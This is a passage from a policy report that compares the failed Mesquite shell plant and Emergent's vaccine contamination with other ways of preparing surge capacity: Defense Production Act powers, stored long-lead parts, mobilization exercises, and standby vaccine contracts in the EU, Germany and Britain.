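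The army stopped work on two of the lines in August 2025 and considered cancelling the project. It lifted the stop-work order in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines and has pledged $200 million of its own money. It expects to start production in 2027, and the army plans for the plant to make 20,000 shell bodies a month. The inspectors complained that the plan did not explain how the plant would reach that rate. They put the army's spending on Mesquite at $469 million, while the army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million.

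Army officials told the inspectors that Mesquite was a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity" and that adapting an existing line should have been faster than obtaining a new one for the M795. They also cited the contractor's 20 years of experience at Scranton. The army's contracting office replied that senior officials had approved the award without competition and that nobody had raised concerns with the office about this approach (Altman 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). General Dynamics maintained that it had "met or exceeded requirements", and a spokesman said ProPublica's reporting mischaracterised the events. Firat Gezen, the executive who proposed the scheme, still defends the equipment as the fastest option available.

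Ordering all three lines at once may have been a reasonable gamble, even though it failed. Each line cost about $156 million by the inspectors' figure. Ordering one line and waiting a year for proof before buying the other two would have saved the army about $313 million if the process failed, but meant 240,000 fewer shells if it worked. At even odds, ordering all three at once made sense only if an extra shell in that year was worth at least $1,300 more than it cost to make. Ukrainian forces were firing about 8,000 shells a day (White 2026, *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million*), so officials could reasonably have thought an extra shell was worth that much.

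The lack of any demonstration is harder to defend. The army says that "formal testing could not occur prior to full machinery installation", which is true of a first article test. But an informal trial of the flow-forming step with some M795 steel did not need a finished factory in Texas. It could have shown whether the central machine was able to shape the metal, though it would not have exposed every later fault, such as the robot arms that caught fire. The army had also assigned almost a third of its target to Mesquite, and in March 2026 officials still had no plan for making those shells elsewhere.

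### Wilkes-Barre as a control

General Dynamics operates the Wilkes-Barre plant as well as Mesquite, for the same customer and the same shell, yet Wilkes-Barre makes 21,000 bodies a month as planned. Neither general incompetence at General Dynamics nor the pressure of the emergency can therefore explain why Mesquite fell short. The most obvious difference is that Wilkes-Barre was already making shell bodies and did not depend on the Turkish process.

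Scranton complicates this explanation. It too had a proven method and an experienced workforce, but it reached less than half its target because of problems upgrading its equipment. A plant's experience shows that it can make an acceptable product at the rate it has already achieved. It is weaker evidence that the plant can more than double that rate, since new machines have to be installed and proved even when the method is old. Wilkes-Barre may also have had an easier target, so it is an imperfect control.

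Production of other munitions has run into similar trouble. In December, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reported that a contractor had delivered only 1.5 percent of the new 120 mm tank shells due between 2021 and 2026.

### The standby vaccine plants of 2012

The Mesquite plant was built in a hurry during a war. The US health department had tried to avoid such a rush by preparing vaccine plants years ahead. In 2012, after the 2009 influenza pandemic raised concerns about American vaccine production, it created the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. The three centres were supposed to make vaccines and drugs quickly in a pandemic and help develop them in normal times.

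The contracts went to Emergent BioSolutions, Novartis and the Texas A&M University System. A fact sheet from ASPR (2012), the department's preparedness office, lists the government's share as $399.7 million, of which $163.2 million was for Emergent over eight years. The centres had to pay 35 percent of the construction costs, so some of their own money was at risk.

The centres got little practice at the task the government had chosen them for. Before COVID-19, the department paid them to make small batches of drug substances for other manufacturers, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Small batches keep some staff and equipment in use, but they do not show that a plant can run large tanks week after week, with many new workers, and keep every batch clean. In production-line terms, the centres were warm for development work but nearly cold for mass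 production.

In 2020 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the branch of the department that funds emergency medicines, reserved capacity at two of the centres without competition, for nearly $900 million in total. BARDA feared that private companies might otherwise take the space first, according to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*. This was a sensible fear, because vaccine developers were looking for factories all over the world. Texas A&M describes the 2012 decision to create its centre as an important success, but the results in Baltimore were much worse.

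### Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore

Emergent's $628 million contract of May 2020 required the company to keep its reserved capacity "in a state of readiness" for manufacturing to FDA standards. The government already had evidence that the Baltimore plant, known as Bayview, did not meet those standards. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and a second congressional committee, quotes a BARDA analysis from 1 April that found "substantial evidence" of non-compliance. FDA inspectors who visited that month found that the company had not trained employees for their particular jobs or done enough to prevent mix-ups and contamination.

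On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and that he had warned senior executives for years. In July the company finalized contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. It began making AstraZeneca's vaccine for commercial use at the end of that month, before fixing all the problems.

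Staffing was one of the weakest points. That summer, Emergent told the government that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November, microbes contaminated seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca sent specialists, who blamed the contamination partly on poor cleaning. They saw one person without a hair net and another sitting on the floor of the manufacturing area. The plant also changed quality directors twice in eight months.

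The best-known failure came in February 2021, when AstraZeneca's virus got into a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at Emergent's plant. Both vaccines consist of modified viruses grown in cells, so a trace of one can spoil a batch of the other. Workers had failed to properly decontaminate or dispose of waste. Johnson & Johnson detected an abnormal result on 5 March, but Emergent did not inform AstraZeneca and the government until 26 March. The government halted production in April.

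The committees' figures allow an estimate of y for the whole plant. Before the halt, Emergent lost about 240 million doses to poor quality. Another 60 million expired in quarantine, and the FDA eventually released about 180 million after testing. The plant resumed production for Johnson & Johnson in August 2021 and continued until February 2022, making the equivalent of about 225 million doses. The company or its customer had rejected or abandoned 90 million of these by May 2022, and the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) announced in August that the other 135 million would also be destroyed. Of the roughly 705 million doses that the plant started, about a quarter passed. None of the doses made after the restart passed, although the FDA had inspected the repairs and had not objected to the plant reopening.

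*Legislators blast Emergent officials at House hearing* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that Emergent's chief executive, Robert Kramer, apologised to Congress in May 2021 but argued that the company had completed in months a transfer of production that normally takes one to two years. That speed helps explain the inexperienced staff, but not why employees removed labels marking a possible quality problem from two containers of vaccine about an hour before an FDA tour and put them back afterwards. A consultant hired by Emergent concluded that they had done so to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

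Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, told committee staff "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's earlier manufacturing experience would carry over to the new vaccines. An AstraZeneca representative thought the building was suitable and could have worked with proper controls and training. If so, the government's investment since 2012 had produced a usable factory without the organisation needed to run it.

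### Paying for readiness before anyone had proved it

Neither plant had routinely made the product the government needed at anything like the required scale. The health department and the army also committed money before seeing proof of acceptable output, although officials knew of specific reasons for doubt. The health department paid Emergent monthly to reserve capacity and stopped only after the contamination. The army paid as work on the lines progressed, including $26.3 million in December 2025 for two lines that had never produced a usable shell.

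The two plants failed for different reasons, so the likely remedies differ too. Bayview could make good vaccine some of the time, so regular production at scale might have trained the staff and exposed the bad habits before 2020. Practice would have done little for Mesquite as long as its equipment could not shape the steel. That equipment needed to be demonstrated before the army bought the lines. Mesquite is also weaker evidence about standby capacity, because nobody had held it in reserve. It shows what can happen when a government has too little reserve capacity and has to add more in a hurry.

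Some failures were also harder to see than others. Workers can see a mangled shell on the factory floor, but a contaminated vaccine looks like a good one until a laboratory tests it. A standby AI system could fail visibly, by not working at all on the networks it has to defend, or less visibly, by working in most cases and causing damage in the rest. Its operators would find the second kind of failure much harder to notice in an emergency.

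Cancelling the contracts did not recover the money already paid. When the health department ended Emergent's contract in November 2021, it saved $320 million in future payments but did not ask for a refund of any of the $330 million it had already paid. It ended the contract by agreement rather than for default, partly to avoid a long legal fight. A former army official gave ProPublica much the same reason for not terminating the Mesquite contract for default. The army says it will recover its money through discounts on later orders from General Dynamics.

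## Mobilization planning, priority powers and exercises

Planners can also prepare for a crisis without buying a factory. They can find out who makes each part, store the parts that take longest to obtain, decide whose orders go first, and rehearse. All of this costs far less than the Mesquite or Baltimore plants did. The United States has tried most of it since the 1930s, with mixed results.

### Educational orders and wartime conversion

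In June 1938 Congress allowed the US Army to place "educational orders", small contracts that paid a civilian firm to learn how to make a military product. The army wanted the goods less than it wanted the tools, the production plans and proof that the firm could do the work. The programme began with only $2 million a year. In 1939 the gunmaker Winchester received an educational order for 500 of the army's new M1 rifles, and a contract for 65,000 followed within months.

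An educational order lets a manufacturer complete part of qualification in peacetime. A similar order for a few hundred shell bodies might have exposed the faults in Mesquite's process before the army bought three production lines.

It is hard to tell how much the orders sped up American rearmament. They covered few products, and two years after the law passed, the fall of France led the government to order weapons in bulk. The army also tended to choose capable firms, which would probably have done well anyway.

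Converting civilian industry took years even for the best manufacturers. Chrysler, which was unusually fast, agreed in August 1940 to build a tank plant and completed its first tank the following April. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 but did not reach its peak rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Carmakers kept making civilian cars until February 1942. American munitions output peaked near the end of 1943, which fits Cancian's estimate of five years from the first expansion in 1938.

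A country might not be able to expand production as much now as in those five years. In 1940 the United States had millions of unemployed workers and a great deal of idle machinery, so the first part of the expansion took little away from civilians. Weapons were also simpler then.

### Mothballed ammunition plants

After 1945 the army kept many of its ammunition plants in reserve instead of selling them. The Badger plant in Wisconsin, which made propellant, ran from 1943 to 1945, reopened in 1951 for the Korean War and again in 1966 for Vietnam, and closed for the last time in 1975. Scott estimates that keeping a plant in reserve cost less than 1 percent of its replacement value a year.

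Reopening an idle plant added the cost of repairing machinery that had gone unused for years and of hiring and training a new workforce. It also took time, during which the army had to rely on existing stocks. In 1952, two years into the Korean War, the army ordered its units in Korea to ration ammunition while it waited for new production, Loidolt recounts. The war had strained supplies of hand grenades, heavy mortars and 155 mm howitzers.

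The upkeep figure therefore makes mothballing look cheaper than it was. Birkler's minimum restart time for simple items such as ammunition is 18 months, and the owner of a plant that takes that long must also store 18 months of wartime consumption. A mothballed plant is still better than no plant, because without it the army would have needed even more stock or rationed for longer.

### What a priority rating can move

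Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original law had seven parts. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices. The remaining parts let the government have its orders filled first, invest in production and arrange cooperation between companies.

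The first power works through priority ratings. When an agency places a rated order, the supplier must normally accept it and deliver it before any unrated order that would delay it. The supplier then puts the same rating on the orders it places for parts and materials, so the priority passes down the supply chain. Ratings have two levels, and the higher one takes precedence. If two orders at the same level conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

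A priority rating moves an order up the queue, so its value depends on which other orders are waiting. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips a month and sells 950 to carmakers and 50 to a missile company. A rated order could triple the missile company's supply in a month, while the carmakers would wait for 100 of their chips. Now suppose a plant makes 100 rocket motors a month and two missile programmes want 80 each. If one programme had a higher rating, it would get 80 motors and the other would get 20, but the army would still have 100 in total.

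Rocket motors are close to the second case because they have almost no civilian market. Most Pentagon contracts already carry the lower rating, so giving a missile contract the same rating doesn't move it ahead of other weapons. Priority powers are therefore weakest for some of the parts that most often delay missile production.

Priority powers could do more for a standby AI system than for a factory. Inference compute has an enormous civilian market, and a data centre can move processors from one customer's work to another's much faster than a factory can install a machine. A government that had settled the legal and technical details beforehand might obtain computing power within hours. It would still need trained operators and access to the networks under attack, which a priority rating does not provide.

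Agencies can use the power to invest to add capacity, by offering grants, loans and commitments to buy a product, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. In October 2022 the White House authorised the use of this power to expand weapons production for Ukraine. But a grant does not shorten the time it takes to build a test machine or qualify a new supplier. The new tools for the Javelin missile took about three years to come into use, even with emergency funding.

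The third power protects companies from antitrust law when they make agreements for national defence at the government's request. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to seek such agreements on munitions, citing "systemic constraints" in the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). The published order did not explain how the agreements would go beyond the Pentagon's existing dealings with contractors. The agreements could be useful if they let rival missile makers compare their demands on a shared supplier, which the firms might otherwise hesitate to do.

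### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, but the law lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025.

According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones during the 2025 lapse of the Defense Production Act, though they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. A short lapse therefore does less harm to established programmes than to a new supplier or an emergency purchase. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements.

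Congress has since extended the law three times, by a few months each time. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs to 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would renew the law for five years and make other changes. The deadline for funding the government is also 11 December, and Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal.

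The extension was part of a stopgap funding law that also limits munitions production. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law, signed on 2 September, bars the Pentagon from using the law's funds to raise production rates above what 2026 funding can sustain. Such limits are standard in stopgap laws, and Congress can make exceptions. The law preserved the Pentagon's power to put its orders first but restricted its ability to order more while a war was using up missiles. The Pentagon's comptroller has put the cost of rebuilding the munitions stock at $45 billion, and officials hope to get some of that money into the next funding bill.

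The investment power also has competing uses, because "national defence" is a broad term in the Act. Money that could pay for a second source of rocket motors can go to energy projects instead. In April 2026 the president declared five kinds of energy project eligible, including coal and the electricity grid. Budget records in OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* show the government transferring $500 million of the Act's money to the Energy Department and later raising the amount to $910 million. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest recipient was a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

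### Proud Saber 83 and the parts that take longest

Proud Saber 83, an exercise held in 1982, led the Pentagon to expect almost no extra output from a six-month surge in production. The Pentagon blamed slow deliveries of parts, scarce equipment and reliance on sole suppliers. The exercise followed two national command-post exercises, in which officials work through a crisis from their headquarters without moving troops or making anything.

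Lead times alone can produce this result. If a factory could make r extra missiles a month once it had the parts, the slowest part takes ℓ months to arrive, and the surge lasts W months, the number of extra missiles is

**N = r × (W − ℓ), or zero if ℓ is longer than W**

If a missile needs a part that takes nine months to get, a six-month surge would produce no extra missiles, however many workers the factory hires. A twelve-month surge would produce 150 extra missiles, at 50 a month over the last three months.

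Storing the slow parts removes most of this delay. Suppose the nine-month part makes up 10 percent of the missile's cost. Parts for 300 missiles would then cost as much as 30 finished missiles, and would let the factory make 50 extra missiles a month for six months, provided the other parts arrived on time. This bridging stock of components is cheaper than a stock of missiles, but the factory still needs the workers and test equipment to use it.

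The Pentagon normally buys long-lead parts as part of an order for a particular weapon. Loidolt wants Congress to let it buy and store them before it has ordered the weapons they will go into, and regards this as the most important new authority for a surge. Stored parts may deteriorate or become obsolete, but a running line can reduce that risk by using the oldest parts first and replacing them. If the line makes 20 missiles a month, a stock of 300 sets turns over every 15 months. Stored parts therefore work best alongside a running line, since on a cold line they would age unused.

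### Sole suppliers and shared bottlenecks

A Pentagon review of the second and third tiers of the supply chain found that 98 percent of critical components in 35 munitions each had only one source. The second tier sells to the missile maker's direct suppliers, and the third tier sells to the second. Some of the single-source components had only one possible maker. For the rest, the buyer had other possible suppliers but used only one, which is usually easier to fix.

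A single source is not dangerous in itself. A healthy firm with spare capacity and many customers may be more reliable than two struggling ones. The danger comes from the number of such parts. Suppose a missile has 50 critical components, each with one supplier, and each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a serious interruption in any year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops the line is

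**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 percent**

If every component had two suppliers, each able to meet the whole demand, the chance of a stoppage would fall to about 2 percent. Doing this for every component would be far too expensive, and two suppliers may depend on the same firm further down the supply chain. But the calculation shows why a programme can stop frequently even when each supplier looks safe.

Many missiles depend on the same suppliers for solid rocket motors. Their official surge rates can be misleading because each programme office may assume that it will get all the motors it needs. Planners need to add up the demand on each shared supplier across all the weapons that would surge in the same war, which they cannot do from separate forecasts for each missile.

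The Pentagon often does not know enough about lower-tier suppliers to make the calculation. It commissions detailed studies of particular supply chains, and in 2022 it revived a group once known as the Munitions War Rooms to find production bottlenecks and direct money to them. In March 2023 the group became the permanent Joint Production Acceleration Cell. Officials are still collecting basic information about other obstacles. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the cost and time needed to qualify 3D-printed parts.

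### A surge playbook, and a request with 21 days to answer

In a May 2026 article, Loidolt proposes that the Pentagon prepare for a surge the way it prepares for military operations. Officials would first agree on a definition of "surge", which now differs between acquisition rules, strategy papers and the armed services. They would then choose a short list of weapons, perhaps the 14 that a Pentagon council has already picked for faster production, and find out what limits production of each. One missile might need money for a small supplier, another new test equipment, and a third a way to bring back retired workers to train new ones.

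Contracts would require companies and their lower-tier suppliers to regularly report how much they could produce in a surge. The contracts would also include surge clauses, which give the government the option to speed up production or delivery.

The plan would also need tripwires, events agreed in advance that would set it in motion. Loidolt suggests threatening statements or actions by an adversary, identified by the intelligence agencies. Tripwires save decision time, and the vaccine response already has something similar, since CEPI had activated its six networks within three days of WHO's emergency declaration in May. Military tripwires are harder to choose, because governments often make threats they do not carry out, and a visible surge could itself raise tensions. The government will pay for many surges it does not need if it reacts to every threat, but it will lose most of the time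 it hoped to save if it waits for certainty.

The Pentagon did not have this information ready when it needed it. On 5 August 2026, at least three months into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to defence companies and gave them no more than 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries or higher production. Officials had met executives from established contractors and newer weapons companies shortly before he sent the memo (Washington Post report, published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

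Under Loidolt's proposals, officials would already have had much of what the memo asked for. A large contractor can question its own managers and direct suppliers in 21 days, but it can hardly investigate every third-tier firm, where many of the bottlenecks are. It also has a reason to give an optimistic answer, because that answer may bring new orders. A week after the deadline, the stopgap law limited the Pentagon's ability to pay for higher production rates.

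The answers may still have been useful. *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on 21 September that the Pentagon had not disclosed them. The Pentagon has good reason to keep them secret, since an adversary would like to know how quickly the United States can replace its missiles. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell whether the companies found real spare capacity or only promised it.

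### Rehearsing for an unknown virus

Health agencies held several exercises in 2026 on making a vaccine within 100 days. On 3 September, Indonesia's health ministry and CEPI began a two-day exercise in Jakarta for more than 120 experts. CEPI's *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia’s outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026) describes the scenario, in which an invented relative of Nipah virus spreads from livestock to people and then through an international music festival. Participants included regulators, vaccine manufacturers and officials from the ministries of agriculture, defence and foreign affairs. Malaysia, Singapore and Australia sent observers.

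The event brought together people who would have to cooperate in a real outbreak, which has some value in itself. CEPI published its announcement on the opening day, so it includes the exercise's aims but no results.

An exercise in Kuala Lumpur in June produced more detailed findings. CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center invited senior health and defence officials from four continents. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria) describes the scenario, in which a new pathogen of unknown origin appeared on a docked naval ship and at a music festival in a port city. The officials worked in groups through detection, development and preparation for deployment. At each stage they had a limited number of tokens to spend on cards, each describing a capability they could invest in beforehand.

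*Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) combined the results with interviews and a review of published documents. It concluded that health agencies and armed forces already have many of the necessary capabilities, but that nobody has financed, connected or practised them well enough for use in an emergency. For both groups of officials, the top priority was standing finance for developing, testing and manufacturing vaccines and other medical products, including money to start production before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked.

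The health and defence officials disagreed more about early warning. Defence officials favoured ambitious tools, such as environmental sensors and AI systems that track how a pathogen evolves. Health officials doubted that these were ready and preferred agreements that would let military laboratories help with civilian testing. The Bundibugyo outbreak supports the health officials on this point, since the first delay came from a field test that could not detect the virus, and fixing that did not require an advanced sensor.

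Several of the other recommendations would also have helped in that outbreak. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues call for agreed rules on handling samples, and scientists working on Bundibugyo had to wait for samples because nobody had settled the terms of transfer. The recommendations also include a shorter review in other countries once one trusted regulator has issued an emergency authorisation. Participants warned that a country may be slower to report an outbreak if it expects to be last in line for the vaccine, so sharing doses matters for speed too.

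The ranking is weaker evidence. CEPI commissioned the study, and the organisers wrote the cards in advance around CEPI's framework and chose participants for their expertise. The winning item also combined research, trials and manufacturing, so it is unsurprising that almost everyone wanted to keep it, and the result gives a funder little help in choosing among the three. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, manufacturing was quick and the efficacy trial was slow, so the next dollar would probably have done more good spent on preparing trials. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues describe their findings as indicative and say that further work must assess whether the proposals are feasible in particular countries.

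### What exercises have changed

The clearest success is probably Nifty Nugget, a 1978 exercise that tested how quickly the United States could mobilize if the Warsaw Pact attacked NATO with little warning. It exposed failures in almost every part of the system, including the movement of troops and supplies. The Pentagon created a joint agency to coordinate deployments the next year, and in 1987 it set up a full military command for transport, which still exists. Congress has now ordered a mobilization study modelled on Nifty Nugget.

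Proud Saber 83 seems to have changed much less than Nifty Nugget. Its findings about why a surge would fail were accurate, and American missile makers ran into the same problems 40 years later, partly because mergers after the Cold War had removed spare capacity that existed in 1982. The contrast with Nifty Nugget suggests that an exercise has more effect when one organisation can take charge of the problem. The Pentagon could reorganise its own transport, but fixing the supply chain meant paying hundreds of private firms, year after year, to keep capacity that no customer was using.

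Loidolt therefore proposes a fund to fix the bottlenecks that exercises uncover, so that officials don't have to wait for the next budget. He also suggests having a factory make a weapon or component at the faster rate. This would cost more than a tabletop exercise and might disrupt normal production, but it would test what participants in a discussion can only assume, such as whether a supplier has the spare machine it reported. The army could add any missiles produced to its stock.

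Vaccine makers have come closer to this kind of test, since the Serum Institute made a Rift Valley fever vaccine at a similar speed the year before the Bundibugyo outbreak. Nobody had similarly practised sending samples across borders or opening an efficacy trial, and both took much longer than they should have.

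## Paying for capacity that is not in use

Exercises and supply-chain surveys are cheap enough to fit into an ordinary budget, but a spare factory costs money every year, possibly for decades, and has no sales while it is idle. Governments have tried several kinds of contract to cover that cost, and each fails in a different way.

### Why companies do not keep spare factories

A company weighs the cost of spare capacity against the extra profit it would make in an emergency, while the public should weigh it against the whole loss avoided. Suppose a spare vaccine line costs €50 million a year and the chance of a pandemic is 2 percent a year. In a pandemic, the owner would earn €500 million from the line, and the public would avoid €50 billion in deaths and lost output. The owner's expected gain is then €10 million a year, so the company will not keep the line, although the public's expected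 gain of €1 billion a year is 20 times the cost.

Very high prices in a pandemic could close the gap, but a company that charged what early doses were worth would face public anger and probably price controls, and investors know this in advance. Missile makers are no freer to raise prices in wartime, because their main customer is a government that also decides whether they may export.

Governments have a similar incentive problem. An official who cancels a standby contract saves money this year, while the damage appears only if an emergency comes, perhaps under a different government. Each country can also leave the expense to others, because a factory in one country may supply its neighbours.

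The economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan estimated the public side of the comparison in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022). They considered a worldwide programme that would spend $60 billion at the start on vaccine factories and their supplies, then $5 billion a year, to provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70 percent of the world's people against a new virus within six months. They put the expected net gain at more than $400 billion in present value.

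The estimate depends on past epidemics being a good guide to how often severe pandemics will occur, on scientists finding a vaccine that works, and on factories performing when needed. If only a quarter of the output were usable, as at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, most of the gain would disappear.

Even so, the case for the programme has a wide margin for error. At an illustrative interest rate of 4 percent, it would cost about $7.4 billion a year. Securing even a tenth of the benefit that Barnsley and colleagues estimated for a faster COVID-19 vaccine would justify that cost if the yearly chance of a similar pandemic were above about 0.5 percent.

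### A yearly fee for reserved capacity

The European Union pays vaccine makers to keep part of their capacity available through a network called EU FAB. *Manufacturing capacities for pandemic preparedness* (Holmquist, 2022) sets out the terms on behalf of HERA, the EU's health emergency authority. The companies own their plants and use them for ordinary business. In return for a yearly fee, they stay ready to switch to making a pandemic vaccine and to give the EU's orders priority. The budget is €160 million a year for up to eight years.

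The EU signed the contracts in June 2023. *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023), from HaDEA, the agency that manages them, puts the reserved capacity at 325 million doses a year, at plants in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. Together, the plants can make mRNA, viral-vector and protein vaccines. If the EU spends the whole budget, it pays about €0.49 a year for each dose of yearly capacity. That covers only priority access to the plants, and the EU would pay for the vaccine separately.

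The price is low because the plants earn most of their income from other work. One of the Spanish contractors, Reig Jofre, reserves up to 30 percent of the yearly capacity of its new plant in Barcelona, according to Catalonia.health. The company can sell the rest as usual.

The delivery terms allow much slower delivery than the 100 Days Mission aims for. Before production starts, the EU has to recognise an emergency, choose a vaccine, agree a supply contract and decide to activate the network. Reig Jofre and its partner CZ Vaccines then have up to 12 months to deliver their assigned doses. If the EU activated them on day 100, the last doses could arrive as late as day 465, though the first would presumably come sooner. The fee therefore shortens the restart but does little to shorten the EU's decision-making. The EU could save some of that time by agreeing supply terms before it knows which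 vaccine it will buy.

In normal times, the companies must keep their equipment up to date, train their staff, monitor their supply chains and stock materials where necessary. Inspectors can check all of this while the plant makes something else. But the duties HaDEA lists do not include a practice run with an unfamiliar antigen, which would show much more than these inspections about how quickly a plant could switch.

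Germany's contracts, signed in May 2022 with BioNTech, IDT Biologika and a partnership of Wacker and CordenPharma, have stricter checks. *Pandemic Preparedness Contracts*, from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the country's vaccine regulator, puts the reserved capacity at 160 million mRNA doses and 80 million viral-vector doses a year. A company that is not ready has up to two years to qualify before its five-year standby term begins. A public centre at the institute audits the companies' plans and monitors their raw materials, production lines and staff. Making qualification a separate phase guards against the mistake the American government made with Emergent.

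The German government expected to spend up to €2.861 billion between 2022 and 2029, according to a Bundestag paper. That is about €358 million a year, more than twice EU FAB's budget, for fewer doses. The comparison is rough, because the German figure is a ceiling set when the government planned to sign with five contractors, and the contracts also cover making and delivering vaccine.

### What BioNTech's closures did to the German reserve

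A plant's owner can still close it after audits show that it is ready. In May 2026 BioNTech announced it would close its German vaccine plants because demand for COVID-19 vaccine had collapsed and it wanted to spend its money on cancer drugs. *BioNTech Factory Closures Spark Concerns Over EU Supplies Amid Trade Tensions* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the company would make its last German batches later that year and leave future production to its American partner, Pfizer.

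BioNTech looked for buyers but found none. According to Anadolu Agency's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor*, the company announced on 28 September that it would close its Tübingen plant at the end of 2027, Marburg in early 2028 and Idar-Oberstein at the end of 2028. The company lost €1.35 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times what Germany had expected to pay all its standby contractors in a full year.

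In August, members of the German parliament asked what the closures meant for the standby contracts. The government answered in the Bundestag's *Wirtschaftliches Potenzial der Biotechnologie und aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der BioNTech SE* (2026) that it would examine the legal consequences if BioNTech could no longer meet its obligations. There may be little to enforce, because BioNTech's five-year term ends in spring 2027, before the first plant closes, if the company counted as ready from the start. An extension needs the company's agreement, and the government's 0.6 percent stake in BioNTech gives it no say in such decisions.

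The government pointed out that it still has two other contractors and a share in EU FAB. This is reassuring for viral-vector and protein vaccines, but less so for mRNA. All of EU FAB's mRNA capacity belongs to Pfizer, which will probably use its European plants to replace BioNTech's production too. Europe would then have fewer independent places to make mRNA vaccines, which were the fastest in 2020.

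A standby fee usually covers only part of what a plant costs, and the rest comes from sales. If sales stop, the government has to pay much more or lose the plant. Germany could have asked for a long notice period before any closure, with an option to take over the equipment or pay the full cost of keeping it. These terms would have raised the fee but given the government time to find another site before the trained staff left.

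EU FAB will soon face a similar decision. Its contracts initially run for four years and can be extended to eight, according to the Spanish Association of Vaccinology. The first term therefore ends in mid-2027, when COVID-19 will be an even weaker argument for the spending.

In 2026 the EU also began to set up a cheaper arrangement called RAMP UP, which HERA describes as a voluntary network that manufacturers and suppliers join free of charge. Members tell HERA what they can make and how far they could increase output, and HERA uses the answers to look for bottlenecks. The Pentagon had to request this kind of information from missile makers in the middle of a war. But RAMP UP does not reserve any capacity, so a member could sell its capacity to someone else on the day an emergency begins.

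### A national plant with routine work

Britain chose to give a vaccine plant regular customers. In late 2022 it completed a ten-year agreement with Moderna, which built a factory at Harwell in Oxfordshire to supply the National Health Service with mRNA vaccines. According to Moderna, the plant can make 100 million doses a year and could make up to 250 million in a pandemic. The UK government's *Millions of vaccines to be made in Oxfordshire* records that the company also promised to invest more than £1 billion in British research. Canada and Australia have made similar long-term agreements with Moderna, for plants near Montreal and in Melbourne.

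This arrangement is the closest a vaccine factory comes to a warm missile line. The public pays for readiness mainly through the vaccines it buys, so it gets usable doses for its money each year. The plant also has to pass inspections with real products, and its staff practise commercial production, which Emergent's staff rarely did before 2020.

How warm the Harwell plant is depends on how much it makes. Unless it exports a great deal, its normal output is probably well below 100 million doses a year. That would be more than one dose for everyone in Britain, and the health service offers COVID-19 boosters mainly to older people and those with weak immune systems. If normal output is that low, reaching 250 million would be a much larger jump than the official figures suggest, and the Scranton shell plant shows that an experienced workforce does not guarantee such a jump. Filling the vials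 could also limit supply, because Harwell's manufacturing building makes only the active ingredient.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the price is fair. pharmaphorum's *UK, Moderna formalise 10-year vaccines alliance* estimates the partnership's value at about $1.2 billion, but the government withheld the financial terms as commercially sensitive. The official notice on Find a Tender, Britain's procurement site, shows that the government awarded the contract without competition, under an exemption for defence and security. Speed was a reasonable motive in 2022, but awarding the contract this way left voters and rival manufacturers unable to compare the deal with a fee like the EU's.

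| Arrangement | Capacity in a pandemic | Known cost | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU FAB | 325 million doses a year | €160 million a year (budget) | 4 years, extendable to 8 |
| German contracts | 240 million doses a year | Up to €2.861 billion for 2022–29, planned for five contractors | 5 years once ready, extendable to 8 |
| Britain and Moderna | 250 million doses a year | Undisclosed, estimated at $1.2 billion in total | 10 years |

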